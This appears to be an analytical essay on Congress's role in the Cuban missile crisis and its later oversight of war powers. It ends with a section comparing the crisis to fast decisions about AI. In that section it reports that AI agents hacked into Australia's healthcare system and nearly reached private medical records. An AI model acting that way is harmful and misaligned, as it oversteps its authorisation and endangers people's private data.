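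Some members of Congress wanted something like the Formosa resolution of 1955, which authorised the president to use force. The administration worried that if Khrushchev was arming Cuba because he feared an invasion, authorising one would give him more reason to do so. On 6 September he complained to Stewart Udall, the Secretary of the Interior, about senators who wanted to attack Cuba. Udall replied that a few people in Congress might call for an invasion but that the president made the policy. An internal memorandum the next day included the objection that authorising the president to use the armed forces against Cuba seemed to imply an attack.

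Hulme reports that the White House, including Kennedy himself, helped draft the resolution to head off something stronger. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deschler's Precedents*, a collection of rulings and past practice, notes that the president had not requested this resolution, though presidents had requested others of its kind. Both accounts can be true, since Congress wanted to act and the administration tried to make the result milder.

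Rusk told Congress on 17 September that a concurrent resolution would be useful, chiefly as a signal to Moscow. Both houses pass a concurrent resolution, but the president does not sign it and it does not have the force of law. The leaders of Congress preferred a joint resolution, which the president signs into law. They said Kennedy's signature would join him to the declaration and strengthen it, and that a joint resolution could "avoid constitutional arguments" over who controlled the armed forces.

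The Senate passed the Cuba resolution by 86 to 1 on 20 September, according to Voteview's *87th Congress > Senate > Vote 395*. The House passed it on 26 September, after voting 251 to 140 against sending it back to committee. Bundy later gave the final House vote as 386 to 7, but the House's own precedents give 384 to 7. Kennedy signed the resolution on 3 October, less than two weeks before the U-2 photographed the missiles.

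*Public Law 87-733* (U.S. Congress, 1962) states that the United States is "determined" to do three things. The first, in clause (a), is to prevent, "by whatever means may be necessary, including the use of arms", Cuba's government from spreading aggression or subversion in the hemisphere by force or the threat of force. The second, in clause (b), is to prevent the creation or use in Cuba of an "externally supported military capability" that endangers American security. The third, in clause (c), is to work with the OAS and with "freedom-loving Cubans" for Cuban self-determination.

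The table compares the wording of the Cuba resolution with the three other "area resolutions" of the period, which concerned the use of force in particular regions. The texts and votes come from the House precedents, except the higher figure for the House vote on Cuba.

| Resolution | Central words about force | Gives the current president a role? | House vote | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
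| Formosa, January 1955 | The president "hereby is authorized to employ the Armed Forces" | Yes | 410–3 | 85–3 |
| Middle East, March 1957 | The United States "is prepared to use armed forces" if the president finds it necessary | Yes | 350–60 | 72–19 |
| Cuba, October 1962 | "The United States is determined" to prevent certain things | No | 386–7 | 86–1 |
| Gulf of Tonkin, August 1964 | Congress "approves and supports the determination of the President" to take all necessary measures | Yes | 416–0 | 88–2 |

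### Whether Congress had authorised force

The usual view is that Congress had no part in the decision. Arthur Schlesinger, who had worked in Kennedy's White House, wrote that Congress "played no role at all" and that Kennedy called in its leaders to inform them. The political scientist Graham Allison, who wrote a standard study of the crisis, described Congress's direct role as "Zero—none at all". Hulme quotes both and agrees with them about the deliberations from 16 October onwards.

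Hulme (2023) disagrees, arguing in *Remembering the Cuban Missile Crisis* that Congress had formally authorized the use of force before the crisis, and that people should therefore stop citing it as the model of a president acting alone. A good deal of evidence from 1962 supports this argument. Katzenbach spoke of "statutory" as well as constitutional authority. Sorensen listed a blockade that would rest on the Rio Treaty and either a declaration of war or the Cuba Resolution, as if either would suffice. Abram Chayes, the State Department's chief lawyer, was in Paris on 18 and 19 October but helped to write the proclamation when he returned. He told reporters on 23 October that the resolution was a source of law for the quarantine.

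Later evidence also suggests that Congress had authorised Kennedy's action. Chayes testified in 1970 and 1988 that it had, and a 1973 Senate report listed the Cuba resolution with those on Formosa and the Middle East as a precedent for authorising force. The House precedents print it in a section on laws that authorised military action, but that section also includes an October 1962 concurrent resolution on Berlin that expressed only the "sense of the Congress", so the section's heading is weak evidence. The statements of the 1970s also came during a dispute over Vietnam, when members had reason to show that Congress had shared in earlier decisions about war.

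The main difficulty for Hulme is the resolution's text, which does not authorise anyone to do anything. The only president it names is James Monroe, who had warned European powers away from the hemisphere in 1823. Congress had written an authorisation for Formosa seven years earlier, but on Hulme's own account the administration resisted that kind of wording for Cuba, and Democrats removed the most aggressive language. It is hard to read the resolution as granting a power that its drafters deliberately left out.

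The resolution's wording on arms is also a problem, because "by whatever means may be necessary, including the use of arms" appears in clause (a), which is about Cuba spreading aggression abroad. Clause (b), which fits the missiles much better, says only that the United States is determined to prevent a military build-up in Cuba. In the 2021 article, Hulme quotes the two clauses with the middle cut out, so the use of arms appears to apply to the build-up. George Ball remembered the resolution the same way. The 2023 article prints the clauses separately and acknowledges that the wording is ambiguous.

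Hulme answers that the vagueness was diplomatic and that Congress plainly intended the president to remove any nuclear missiles the Soviets sent, by force if necessary. Some members certainly thought so, but others thought they were voting for less. In *Expressing the Determination of the United States*, a speech during the House debate, the Texas congressman Dowdy (1962) described the measure as an official protest to Khrushchev and supported it "weak though our protest may be". His speech shows that a member could vote for the resolution without thinking that he was authorising a war, though it cannot establish what nearly four hundred members meant.

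The joint resolution made the text law, but a law can state a policy without giving anyone new power to carry it out, so the choice of a joint resolution does not settle the question of Kennedy's authority either. The leaders' wish to avoid constitutional arguments can mean, as Hulme believes, that Congress wanted to remove any doubt about his authority. It can equally mean that Congress wanted to express unity without answering the question. The second explanation seems more likely because the text leaves the question open.

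Writers on war powers have mostly rejected Hulme's reading or ignored the resolution, as Hulme acknowledges. Wilt (2019), for example, writes that it "expressed the sentiments of Congress" and that Kennedy imposed the quarantine on his own. Kennedy's own statements are similar. Before Congress voted, he said he had "full authority now to take such action". In his letter to Khrushchev on 22 October, he described the resolution as Congress "expressing its support" for a policy he had already declared. According to the October memorandum, he could order a blockade "with or without" the resolution.

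Hulme's side has a better argument than the comparison with Formosa. The Supreme Court accepted in 1800 that Congress could authorise hostilities by statute, without a declaration of war, and the president has a duty to carry out the laws. Once Congress had declared in law that the United States was determined to prevent a dangerous foreign military capability in Cuba, Kennedy could claim to be carrying out that law. The argument is reasonable for a limited measure such as stopping weapons at sea. It would be much weaker for an invasion by 250,000 men, because that is too large a step to infer from a clause that does not mention the use of arms.

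The resolution is best understood as partial legal support. Kennedy could cite a law that Congress had passed almost unanimously in favour of his aim, but no sentence in it gave him the power to use force. Hulme doubts that the law would meet the standard that the War Powers Resolution set in 1973.

### Whether Congress influenced him anyway

Hulme's second claim, that pressure from Congress helped push Kennedy into acting whatever the resolution authorised, is more convincing. Kennedy publicly warned the Soviets on 4 and 13 September, when members were accusing him of weakness, and those warnings made it very hard for him to accept the missiles. Bundy later wrote that after the votes no president could have denied that keeping such missiles out of Cuba was national policy. When the missiles were found, McNamara said he saw them as mainly a domestic political problem rather than a military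 one.

President Kennedy and his brother Robert agreed that Congress would have impeached the president if he had done nothing. Robert Kennedy's memoir places the exchange after the president had announced the quarantine, when both men had reason to reassure themselves that they had had no choice. Democrats controlled both houses, and impeachment was probably never likely. The remark is better evidence of how politically vulnerable the president felt than of what Congress would have done.

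The pressure explains why Kennedy acted better than it explains how. Congress had said it wanted the Soviet build-up stopped, but it had not taken a position on the question his advisers spent the week debating, which was whether to choose a blockade, an air strike, an invasion or a private deal. The senators who spoke most forcefully on 22 October wanted something other than what he had chosen. Hulme therefore goes too far in arguing that Kennedy had little need to consult Congress because its position was already clear.

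Khrushchev noticed the pressure too, and wrote to Kennedy on 28 September that carrying out the resolution would mean the beginning of war. Hulme cites the political scientist Roseanne McManus, who argues that Congress's firmness later helped persuade the Soviets that Kennedy's threats were serious. That is plausible, but the Soviets could also see American ships, bombers and troops moving, and it is hard to separate the effect of the votes from the effect of those movements.

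### Whether technology had changed the Constitution

Some defenders of Kennedy's conduct do not rely on the resolution. Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, argued that "technology has modified the Constitution" for decisions that risk war. In his view, secrecy, complexity and lack of time meant that only the president could make them. Allison (1976), in *Making War*, took up the idea and described the ExComm as a "partial equivalent" of what the framers had intended, because it brought several kinds of expertise to the decision.

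The argument about time is strongest for a missile already in flight, when a president might have minutes to respond. Kennedy had six days before he announced anything. Allison concedes that Congress had time to pass a resolution, and puts more weight on unity, secrecy and flexibility, but later in the same article he names lack of time as the most important constraint. The first account fits the week better, because Kennedy mainly lacked a way to hold a vote without alerting Moscow. Missiles made that secrecy more valuable, though generals had wanted surprise long before missiles existed.

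The ExComm was also a poor substitute for Congress. By Allison's own description, the framers wanted any decision to go to war to combine the judgement of officials who were elected by different groups of voters and could check one another. Kennedy and Vice President Johnson were the only committee members who held elected office, and voters had chosen them on the same ticket.

Allison makes the better point that consulting a few senators could not have given Kennedy the approval of Congress as an institution. Bringing in Russell and Fulbright on 17 October would have given him two more opinions but no additional legal power, because only a vote of both houses could provide that.

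In a later article, Hulme turns the argument about pressure into a general theory. A president who uses force alone takes the blame if it fails, and takes more of it if Congress was against the idea. In Hulme's model, a president who goes to war without a vote expects a payoff of

U = p − sf − (1 − p)kf/β

where f is the amount of force, s is the cost of each unit of it, β is the level of informal support in Congress and k sets the size of the blame. The chance of winning, p, is f/(f + t), with t standing for the strength of the enemy. The last term is the expected blame for losing, which rises with the force used and falls as support in Congress grows. A formal vote removes that term. With s = 0.25, t = 1 and k = 0.5, for instance, the president's best choice of f is about 0.41 when β is 1, 0.73 when β is 2, and 1 after a formal vote. Presidents should therefore risk more force when Congress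 supports them, and most of all when it has voted.

Hulme tests this on nearly two hundred crises since the Second World War, measuring support in Congress by leading members' floor speeches. No president since the Korean War has begun a full-scale war without formal authorisation, although presidents often order smaller operations alone, usually with informal support in Congress. Hulme counts the missile crisis among the cases in which a president was ready for a major war and had authorisation. That depends on reading the Cuba Resolution as an authorisation, which is disputed. If it authorised nothing, Kennedy is a counterexample, because he risked a full-scale war without a vote. The finding about informal support fits 1962 much better, since members of Congress had been demanding action on Cuba for weeks.

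## What Congress learned later and the consultation rules it wrote

Congress never fully investigated how Kennedy and his advisers had chosen the blockade. Its committees spent much of early 1963 on Cuba, but they mostly asked why the United States had found the missiles so late and what Soviet forces were still there. Officials misled the committees about the delay and about the settlement, which had included a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Congress first wrote a general rule on consultation in 1973, mainly because of Vietnam.

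### The promise to remove the Jupiters

The United States had deployed its Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey only about a year before the crisis, and they were already obsolete. On 27 October, Khrushchev demanded the removal of those in Turkey. The ExComm agreed that giving them up under Soviet pressure would shake NATO allies' confidence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *“Black Saturday” Threatens a Calamity*. Kennedy's formal reply that evening offered only a promise not to invade Cuba.

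Kennedy also called a smaller group into his office to decide what his brother should tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in person. Rusk suggested saying that there could be no bargain over the Turkish missiles, but that the president was determined to remove them and would do so once the crisis was over. The others quickly agreed, and the group decided to tell nobody outside the room.

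Bundy later listed nine people at that meeting: the president, Robert Kennedy, Rusk, McNamara, Ball, Gilpatric, Thompson, Sorensen and himself. Burr and Nuti give the same nine names in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. However, Sorensen spoke of six people and Rusk named five, in accounts that the National Security Archive reprints. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that only two or three people in Washington knew besides the president and himself.

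Bundy's list of the men who knew of the promise omits Vice President Johnson, Dillon, McCone and Taylor, four of the ExComm's thirteen members. So Kennedy hid the promise from three of the five men whose offices the law tied to the National Security Council. McCone had openly argued for a public exchange of missiles and Johnson had given the idea some support, so opposition to a trade does not explain all four exclusions.

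Holland (2005), in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, suggests that McCone's ties to Eisenhower and other Republicans were the problem. Kennedy intended to mislead Eisenhower about the settlement, and McCone could not help him convincingly if he knew the truth. According to the History News Network, Kennedy telephoned Eisenhower, Truman and Hoover within hours of Khrushchev's announcement on 28 October and deliberately misinformed them.

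Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin left different accounts of their conversation. In *Thirteen Days*, Kennedy refuses any exchange made under threat and adds only that the Jupiters will be gone soon after the crisis. In Dobrynin's cable to Moscow, Kennedy replies that if Turkey is the only obstacle, the president sees no insurmountable difficulty. He asks for four or five months to take the matter through NATO and warns that the president can't say anything about it publicly.

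The cable is the better evidence, because Dobrynin wrote it the same night. Sorensen, who edited *Thirteen Days* after Robert Kennedy's death, also admitted in 1989 that he had cut a passage on this point. Robert Kennedy's diary had been "very explicit" that the Jupiters were part of the deal.

The promise became public slowly:

| Year | What became public |
|---|---|
| 1969 | *Thirteen Days* reveals that the two men discussed the Jupiters, but denies any agreement |
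| 1974 | Khrushchev's memoirs describe a promise to remove missiles from Turkey and Italy in exchange for those in Cuba |
| 1980 | A historian finds evidence of a private promise in declassified American papers |
| 1982 | Several of the American participants confirm a private assurance, but deny that it was a deal |
| 1989 | Sorensen admits that it was part of the deal |
| 1994 | Dobrynin's cable appears in English |

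The historian Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, called Kennedy's private assurance about the Jupiters a "hedged promise". In 1982, Time's *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a statement by participants, argued that Kennedy had already wanted the missiles out and had simply told the Soviets so in private. That was partly true, but he told them in reply to a Soviet demand, to help Khrushchev withdraw, and on condition that Moscow kept quiet. Those circumstances seem enough to call it a deal.

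### What Rusk told the Senate

On 25 January 1963, Rusk and McCone appeared before a closed session of a Senate subcommittee on Latin America. The senators present included Mansfield, Humphrey, Fulbright and Hickenlooper, who had all been at the White House on 22 October. The transcript is the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on Cuban Developments* (1963).

George Aiken, a Republican from Vermont, raised the previous day's news that the United States was withdrawing its missiles from Turkey. He thought the public was bound to connect it with Khrushchev's demand. Rusk answered, accurately, that he had first discussed removing the Jupiters with the Turkish foreign minister in April 1961, that they were obsolete, and that Polaris submarines would replace them. Aiken then asked why, if the missiles were going anyway, the United States had not got something for them. Rusk said it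 would be very hard to trade that kind of modernisation.

Hickenlooper asked whether the removal was "in no way, shape or form, directly or indirectly" connected with the settlement or the discussions over Cuba. "That is correct, sir," Rusk replied.

Rusk knew this was false because he himself had proposed the message to Dobrynin. Bundy later defended the officials' denials as usually true "in the narrowest sense", since they had only denied a deal. That defence does not cover Rusk's answer, because Hickenlooper had asked about any connection at all.

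McCone unknowingly made the denial more convincing by telling the senators, truthfully as far as he knew, that he had visited the Jupiter bases in 1960 and strongly urged Eisenhower to replace the missiles. Hickenlooper, who remembered McCone's earlier arguments, said he agreed with them.

Burr and Nuti report that McNamara also told Congress there had been no deal, but Stennis and some other senators did not believe the denials. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, visited Rome that January and found that almost everyone he spoke to in the Italian leadership also assumed there had been an agreement. Some pointed to the 1 April deadline for starting the removals, which was close to the four or five months that Robert Kennedy had mentioned to Dobrynin. When the Italian prime minister raised the possibility with President Kennedy and McNamara, both denied it.

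The participants argued in Time that Kennedy had promised nothing that needed the approval of Congress. He probably could withdraw the missiles without a vote, but that did not entitle his Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, to give a Senate committee a false account of how the crisis had ended. Khrushchev had received a concession in addition to the promise not to invade. Senators who believed Rusk could easily conclude that military pressure and that promise alone had made Khrushchev give way, and draw the wrong lesson for the next confrontation.

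Secrecy was easier to justify than lying. Publicity could have damaged NATO, and the senators also worried about leaks. Wayne Morse, who chaired the session, had refused to let absent colleagues send their assistants because, he said, "we will never have any check on leaks". Rusk could have asked to discuss the Jupiters privately with Fulbright. Even that request would have been a hint, but the discussion would have let at least one senator judge the settlement.

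### The inquiries into the late discovery

The committees spent more time on what Republicans called the "photo gap". In the spring and summer of 1962, U-2s normally crossed Cuba twice a month. On 10 September, soon after one U-2 had strayed over Soviet territory and another had been lost over China, Rusk and Bundy pressed the CIA to avoid the new anti-aircraft sites. The agency replaced its one remaining September flight with four shorter ones, two offshore and two over small parts of central and eastern Cuba. It also cancelled flights whenever forecasters expected more than 25 per cent cloud, so bad weather delayed the schedule into October.

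As a result, no U-2 photographed the area around San Cristóbal, west of Havana, for 45 days. The first recognisable missile equipment arrived there on 17 or 18 September, and analysts identified it on 15 October. Without the restrictions, they might have found the missiles up to four weeks earlier, though cloud could still have delayed them. The officials had reason to be cautious, since a CIA analysis in October put the odds of losing a U-2 over Cuba at one in six, but they did not want to explain their choice to restrict the flights to Congress.

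Rusk told senators on 17 September that the government's information on missile sites was "very firm" and "of a most reliable sort". A week earlier he had helped to reduce the flights that supplied it. After the discovery, the ExComm said the Soviets had built the sites very quickly, but it did not mention the restrictions on flights. Robert Kennedy knew about them because he had heard McCone protest at length on 4 October.

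In February 1963 Bundy wrote to Rusk, McNamara and McCone to record an agreed position that the president had authorised every flight requested of him. Holland considers this technically correct. The CIA had stopped requesting flights over the dangerous areas after officials made clear they would refuse them.

The executive branch also investigated itself. Holland's *The Politics of Postmortems* compares four secret reviews of the intelligence. The CIA conducted two internally, and they largely agreed on the facts. The intelligence agencies jointly produced a third, which glossed over the missing photographs. The president's board of outside intelligence advisers wrote the last, which put the whole blame on the CIA. *The Aftermath*, a CIA collection of documents, dates the board's report to 4 February 1963, when congressional committees were starting their own hearings.

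Stennis, who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on military preparedness, had promised a full investigation. Senator Strom Thurmond of South Carolina was claiming that 30,000 to 40,000 Soviet troops and 100 to 200 ballistic missiles were still in Cuba, according to Time's *Cuba Building Up Again*. McCone estimated in January that there were 17,000 troops and no offensive missiles. Thurmond was wrong about the missiles, but the Soviet force at the height of the crisis had been much larger than American officials thought.

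The U.S. Army's *Classified Testimony* (1963), a file of statements to Congress, gives some idea of what the committees wanted to know. It includes what McNamara said about Cuba to committees of both houses on at least six days in February, and a CIA statement for Stennis's staff on Cuban support for revolutions elsewhere in Latin America. The CIA statement includes an estimate that 1,000 to 1,500 people went to Cuba for training or indoctrination in 1962. These were sensible subjects for an inquiry into a continuing threat, but they had little to do with how Kennedy made his decisions in October.

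Stennis's subcommittee published its interim report on the Cuban military build-up in May 1963, as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Investigation of preparedness program* (1963). The subcommittee mainly faulted the intelligence analysts, who had been convinced that placing strategic missiles in Cuba would not fit Soviet policy. The analysts were wrong, but regular photographs could have corrected their mistake within days. Coffey, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Redux*, concludes that McCone's testimony obscured the story just enough to keep lawmakers from fully uncovering it. Barrett and Holland, in *Blind over Cuba*, title their chapter on the House inquiry "Stonewalling the House".

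McCone went along with the official account but got little credit for it. On 4 March 1963, after a newspaper column discussed the missing photographs, Kennedy called McCone "a real bastard" in a conversation taped by his recording system. Kennedy and his brother Robert suspected the CIA of protecting its reputation in ways that hurt the administration. McCone had warned in August about missiles and fought to restore the flights, so an honest account would have made him look better than almost anyone else.

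### What the committees did not ask

None of the main inquiries set out to learn why Kennedy had chosen a blockade over an air strike, who had advised him, or why he had kept Congress out. Congress was capable of asking such questions, and senators learned far more about how McNamara had chosen the contractor for the TFX fighter aircraft. In March 1963 he took another Senate subcommittee through four rounds of evaluation and explained why he had overruled officers who preferred Boeing.

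Success was probably the main reason. The missiles were gone, the country had avoided war, and a senator who questioned the policy would have been criticising the president's greatest triumph. Failure attracted more attention, and even in the January session on Cuba, the senators spent a good deal of time on why Kennedy had called off a second air strike at the Bay of Pigs almost two years before.

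Rusk also appealed to them not to let Cuba become "an occasion for our ripping each other apart" when the country needed unity against the Soviet bloc. Morse agreed, and warned that a public argument about past mistakes would help the Soviets. Hickenlooper was less willing to drop the subject, because he thought Robert Kennedy had reopened it with misleading public remarks about the Bay of Pigs.

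The senators also lacked information they needed to judge the policy. Most of them did not know about Operation Mongoose, the secret American campaign to overthrow Castro, which Robert Kennedy oversaw. Holland thinks the campaign played a significant part in causing the crisis. The public did not learn of it until a Senate investigation of the intelligence agencies in the mid-1970s. Without that knowledge, it was easy to dismiss Castro's fear of an American attack as propaganda.

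### The tapes

The public learned in 1973 that Kennedy had recorded his meetings, but could not hear most of the recordings until much later. According to the Deseret News, the Kennedy Library released three hours of crisis recordings in July 1994 and those of 22 October that December, when another ten hours were still under review. The first book of transcripts covering the whole crisis came out in 1997, and the Miller Center's *John F. Kennedy* (2001) republished much of it in a larger edition.

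The tapes let others check the participants' memoirs. They showed how seriously Kennedy had considered on 27 October trading away the Jupiters, while many of his advisers objected. This did not fit the older picture of a president who won by standing firm. The tapes also recorded Russell and Fulbright arguing their side in their own words, whereas memoirs had mostly described them as men who wanted a war.

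That recording came out too late to be of practical use to Congress. By then Kennedy and most of the congressional leaders he had met on 22 October 1962 were dead, and no committee could recall Rusk to explain his testimony, though historians could correct the record.

### The War Powers Resolution

Both sides of the war powers debate that grew out of Vietnam cited the missile crisis. Fulbright complained in 1966 that congressional leaders had been called back to Washington for a briefing on a decision already made. He wrote that he might have recommended something different if he had known the facts in time. When Richard Nixon vetoed the War Powers Resolution on 24 October 1973, he warned that under such a law the United States might have been unable to respond as it had in the crisis. Congress overrode the veto on 7 November.

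The law requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent, and to keep consulting until the forces are out. If Congress has not declared war, the president must also report within 48 hours on the reasons for the action, the legal authority for it, and its expected scope and duration. The president must end the use of force after 60 days unless Congress authorises it or extends the deadline, but can have up to 30 more days if the troops need them to withdraw safely.

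Nixon's warning looks exaggerated when these rules are applied to 1962. The quarantine lasted 27 days, less than half the time limit. Kennedy could have met the reporting rule with little more than a copy of his speech and the proclamation. Only the duty to consult Congress would have required him to act differently, and he had six days to do so.

Even so, Kennedy could probably have avoided serious consultation without clearly breaking the law. The words "in every possible instance" were meant to allow for a sudden attack, when a president may have no time to consult. But the law does not appoint anyone other than the president to judge what is possible, and a president can argue that secrecy made consultation impossible. The law also does not define consultation or specify which members must be consulted. The House committee's demanding definition, which requires that the decision still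 be open, appears only in its report. The law sets no penalty for failing to consult, and courts have generally declined to decide war powers lawsuits brought by members of Congress.

Presidents have also tried to limit who is told. According to the Congressional Research Service, George W. Bush ordered in October 2001 that only eight members of Congress could receive classified briefings on the response to the September 11 attacks. The eight were the party leaders of both houses and the senior members of the two intelligence committees, a group often called the Gang of Eight. Members of both parties objected, and Bush suspended the order after five days. A similar rule in 1962 would have excluded Russell, Fulbright and Vinson, whose committees dealt with the armed forces and foreign policy.

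### Notice to Congress in 2025 and 2026

On 21 June 2025, Washington time, American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites in Iran. The Republican leaders of the House and Senate, Mike Johnson and John Thune, were told beforehand. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, received a short call with few details. Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, were not briefed until afterwards. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, said Congress had been notified once the planes "were safely out" and that this complied with the law. Donald Trump sent the written report on 23 June, within the 48-hour limit.

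Hegseth's answer covered the duty to report but not the separate duty to consult. Planning such a raid takes much longer than a telephone call, so it is hard to argue that consultation was impossible. Kennedy's briefing came too late for congressional leaders to change his decision, but it compares well in one respect, because he told leaders of both parties together before any force was used, more than a day before the Navy began stopping ships.

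In January 2026 Trump gave Congress no advance notice of the raid in which American forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Trump said that Congress tended to leak, and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, said the raid was not the kind of mission that could be disclosed in advance. Surprise mattered more to that raid than to a blockade, which a president has to announce for ships to obey it. But if a president can call consultation impossible because Congress might leak, the duty to consult will seldom apply to the operations that most need a second opinion.

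Congress can still vote to stop an operation after it has begun. Six days after the 2025 strikes on Iran, the Senate voted 53 to 47 against a measure to restrain further action.

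## What the case implies for fast decisions about AI

Kennedy's advisers needed several days to move from favoring an air strike to favoring a blockade, and a government might not have that long in a crisis over artificial intelligence (AI). The 1962 case applies best to AI on this point. It is a poorer guide to how a government learns of a danger, because AI companies now often know about a dangerous system before any president does.

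### What other writers take from the crisis

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI that can do the work of human researchers will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To show what that might feel like, they imagine the past hundred years running ten times as fast. The missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy takes 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, has less than an hour to talk a submarine captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

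They also quote Robert Kennedy's view that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier. They infer that governments should prepare now, because people and institutions will not speed up along with the technology. One preparation they recommend is preventing a few people from gaining extreme power, so their argument about speed does not support leaving decisions to a handful of officials.

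Siobhan Kennedy's Channel 4 News article *How 2026 AI race compares to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026) focuses more on misunderstanding between governments. In September 2026 Australia disclosed that OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked into the country's healthcare system and nearly reached private medical records. Zilan Qian of the think tank GovAI asked what would happen if an American agent hacked a Chinese website. Each government would need a way to convince the other that the agent had acted without orders. Kennedy concludes that Washington and Beijing need a warning system.

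The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals in 1963, the year after the missile crisis. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced a channel with China for AI incidents. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, head of the British intelligence service MI6, was still calling for "crisis hotlines" with China (Pearl, 2026, *U.K. Spy Chief Calls For AI ‘Crisis Hotlines’ With China*).

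The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, expects the closest parallel to the Cuban missile crisis to be a "Taiwan Semiconductor Crisis", in which China tries to take control of the island that makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. He concludes that the United States and China should negotiate limits on AI now rather than wait years, as the superpowers did after Cuba. He thinks China has a strong reason to agree because it is behind and vulnerable to an American attack. But by his own account the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up, and in 1962, while still behind, it secretly sent missiles to Cuba.

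Recent work on AI and nuclear weapons is also mostly about time and judgement:

- Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current systems could flood leaders with information during a crisis and speed up escalation.
- Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, sees benefits as well. AI could help operators spot a faulty sensor or tell a missile launch from a false alarm. But deciding whether a launch is a real threat takes political and military context that the system may lack.
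- *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of how AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises, recounts an earlier argument that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signals on which deterrence depends.

The quarantine was a signal of this kind. It worked partly because Khrushchev had days to respond and the Navy could let a tanker through while both governments thought about what to do next.

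### Six days in fourteen hours

The table divides some of the intervals of October 1962 by ten.

| Interval | Length in 1962 | At ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Private deliberation before Kennedy's announcement | 6 days | 14 hours 24 minutes |
| McNamara's preparation time for an invasion | 7 days | 16 hours 48 minutes |
| Briefing for congressional leaders | About 1 hour | About 6 minutes |
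| Start of that briefing to the television speech | About 90 minutes | About 9 minutes |
| The whole crisis | 13 days | 31 hours 12 minutes |

Bundy brought Kennedy the news at about 8:45 a.m. on 16 October. Fourteen hours later, at nearly eleven that night, an attack was still the leading option, and the advisers did not discuss a blockade in detail until the next afternoon. If they had been forced to decide within those fourteen hours, they would probably have recommended bombing. They would also have lost the nights between meetings, when Ball wrote his memorandum against a surprise attack.

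Six minutes would have been even less useful to the congressional leaders, who already had little time to reconsider. In that time, McCone could have read out part of his intelligence summary, and perhaps one senator could have asked a question.

Legal deadlines would stay the same in a faster crisis unless Congress changed them. The War Powers Resolution gives a president 48 hours to report to Congress, so a 31-hour crisis could begin and end before the report was due. The law also applies only to the armed forces, so it might not cover a decision about an AI model.

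The calculation makes some large assumptions, including that events speed up while human thought does not. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if everything accelerated equally, history would take the same course, only faster. In another version of their thought experiment, technology changes as much as it did over the past century, but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

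The calculation also depends on the assumption that faster technological progress would make crises shorter. The tenfold figure describes progress as a whole, and faster progress might instead bring more crises of ordinary length. That would still strain a government, because the same few officials would have to handle several at once, but each decision could take days. Some parts of a crisis also wouldn't speed up. Ships would still take days to cross the Atlantic, and McNamara would probably still have needed most of his week to assemble an invasion force. A software attack is more likely to fit the compressed timetable.

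Forecasters disagree about how soon AI could cause this kind of acceleration. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

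Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), also expect capabilities to improve quickly. But they argue that human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has its effects.

Both could be right, because one forecast is mostly about what AI can do and the other about what follows from it. A hospital or a ministry adopts a new system only as fast as its staff can change how they work, which is a good reason to doubt that society as a whole will run ten times faster. Slow adoption gives less protection against an agent that breaks into other people's computers, because its victims do not have to adopt anything.

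MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that very capable AI advisers could recover some of the lost time, although human brains and institutional schedules would still limit good decisions. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. An AI adviser might therefore have been more useful to McNamara in counting sorties than to Kennedy in guessing what Khrushchev would do.

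### Who picks the circle

As in 1962, the president does. On 4 October 2026 Donald Trump announced a task force on AI called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law
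- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce

Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Accounts differ on who leads the group. Carter's title names only Clayton, while Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, says Clayton and Andrew Ferguson lead it together. The group reports to Trump and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles.

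None of these six people is a member of Congress, though Vance is president of the Senate under the Constitution. Trump said the force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, but he did not list Congress.

Kennedy wanted the ExComm to run the government's response to one crisis, whereas Trump's task force is meant to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States ahead in AI. Trump also announced the task force publicly, while Kennedy's advisers met in secret for six days. Members of Congress can therefore question its work and ask who else should be on it. But the announcement doesn't require Trump to use the task force in an emergency. Kennedy did most of the work outside the National Security Council, even though the law specified who its members were.

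Trump has also set rules for AI without creating a new body. In a June 2026 memorandum, he told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster while keeping the systems controllable and accountability clear, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The memorandum, like the one Kennedy used to create the ExComm, needed no vote in Congress.

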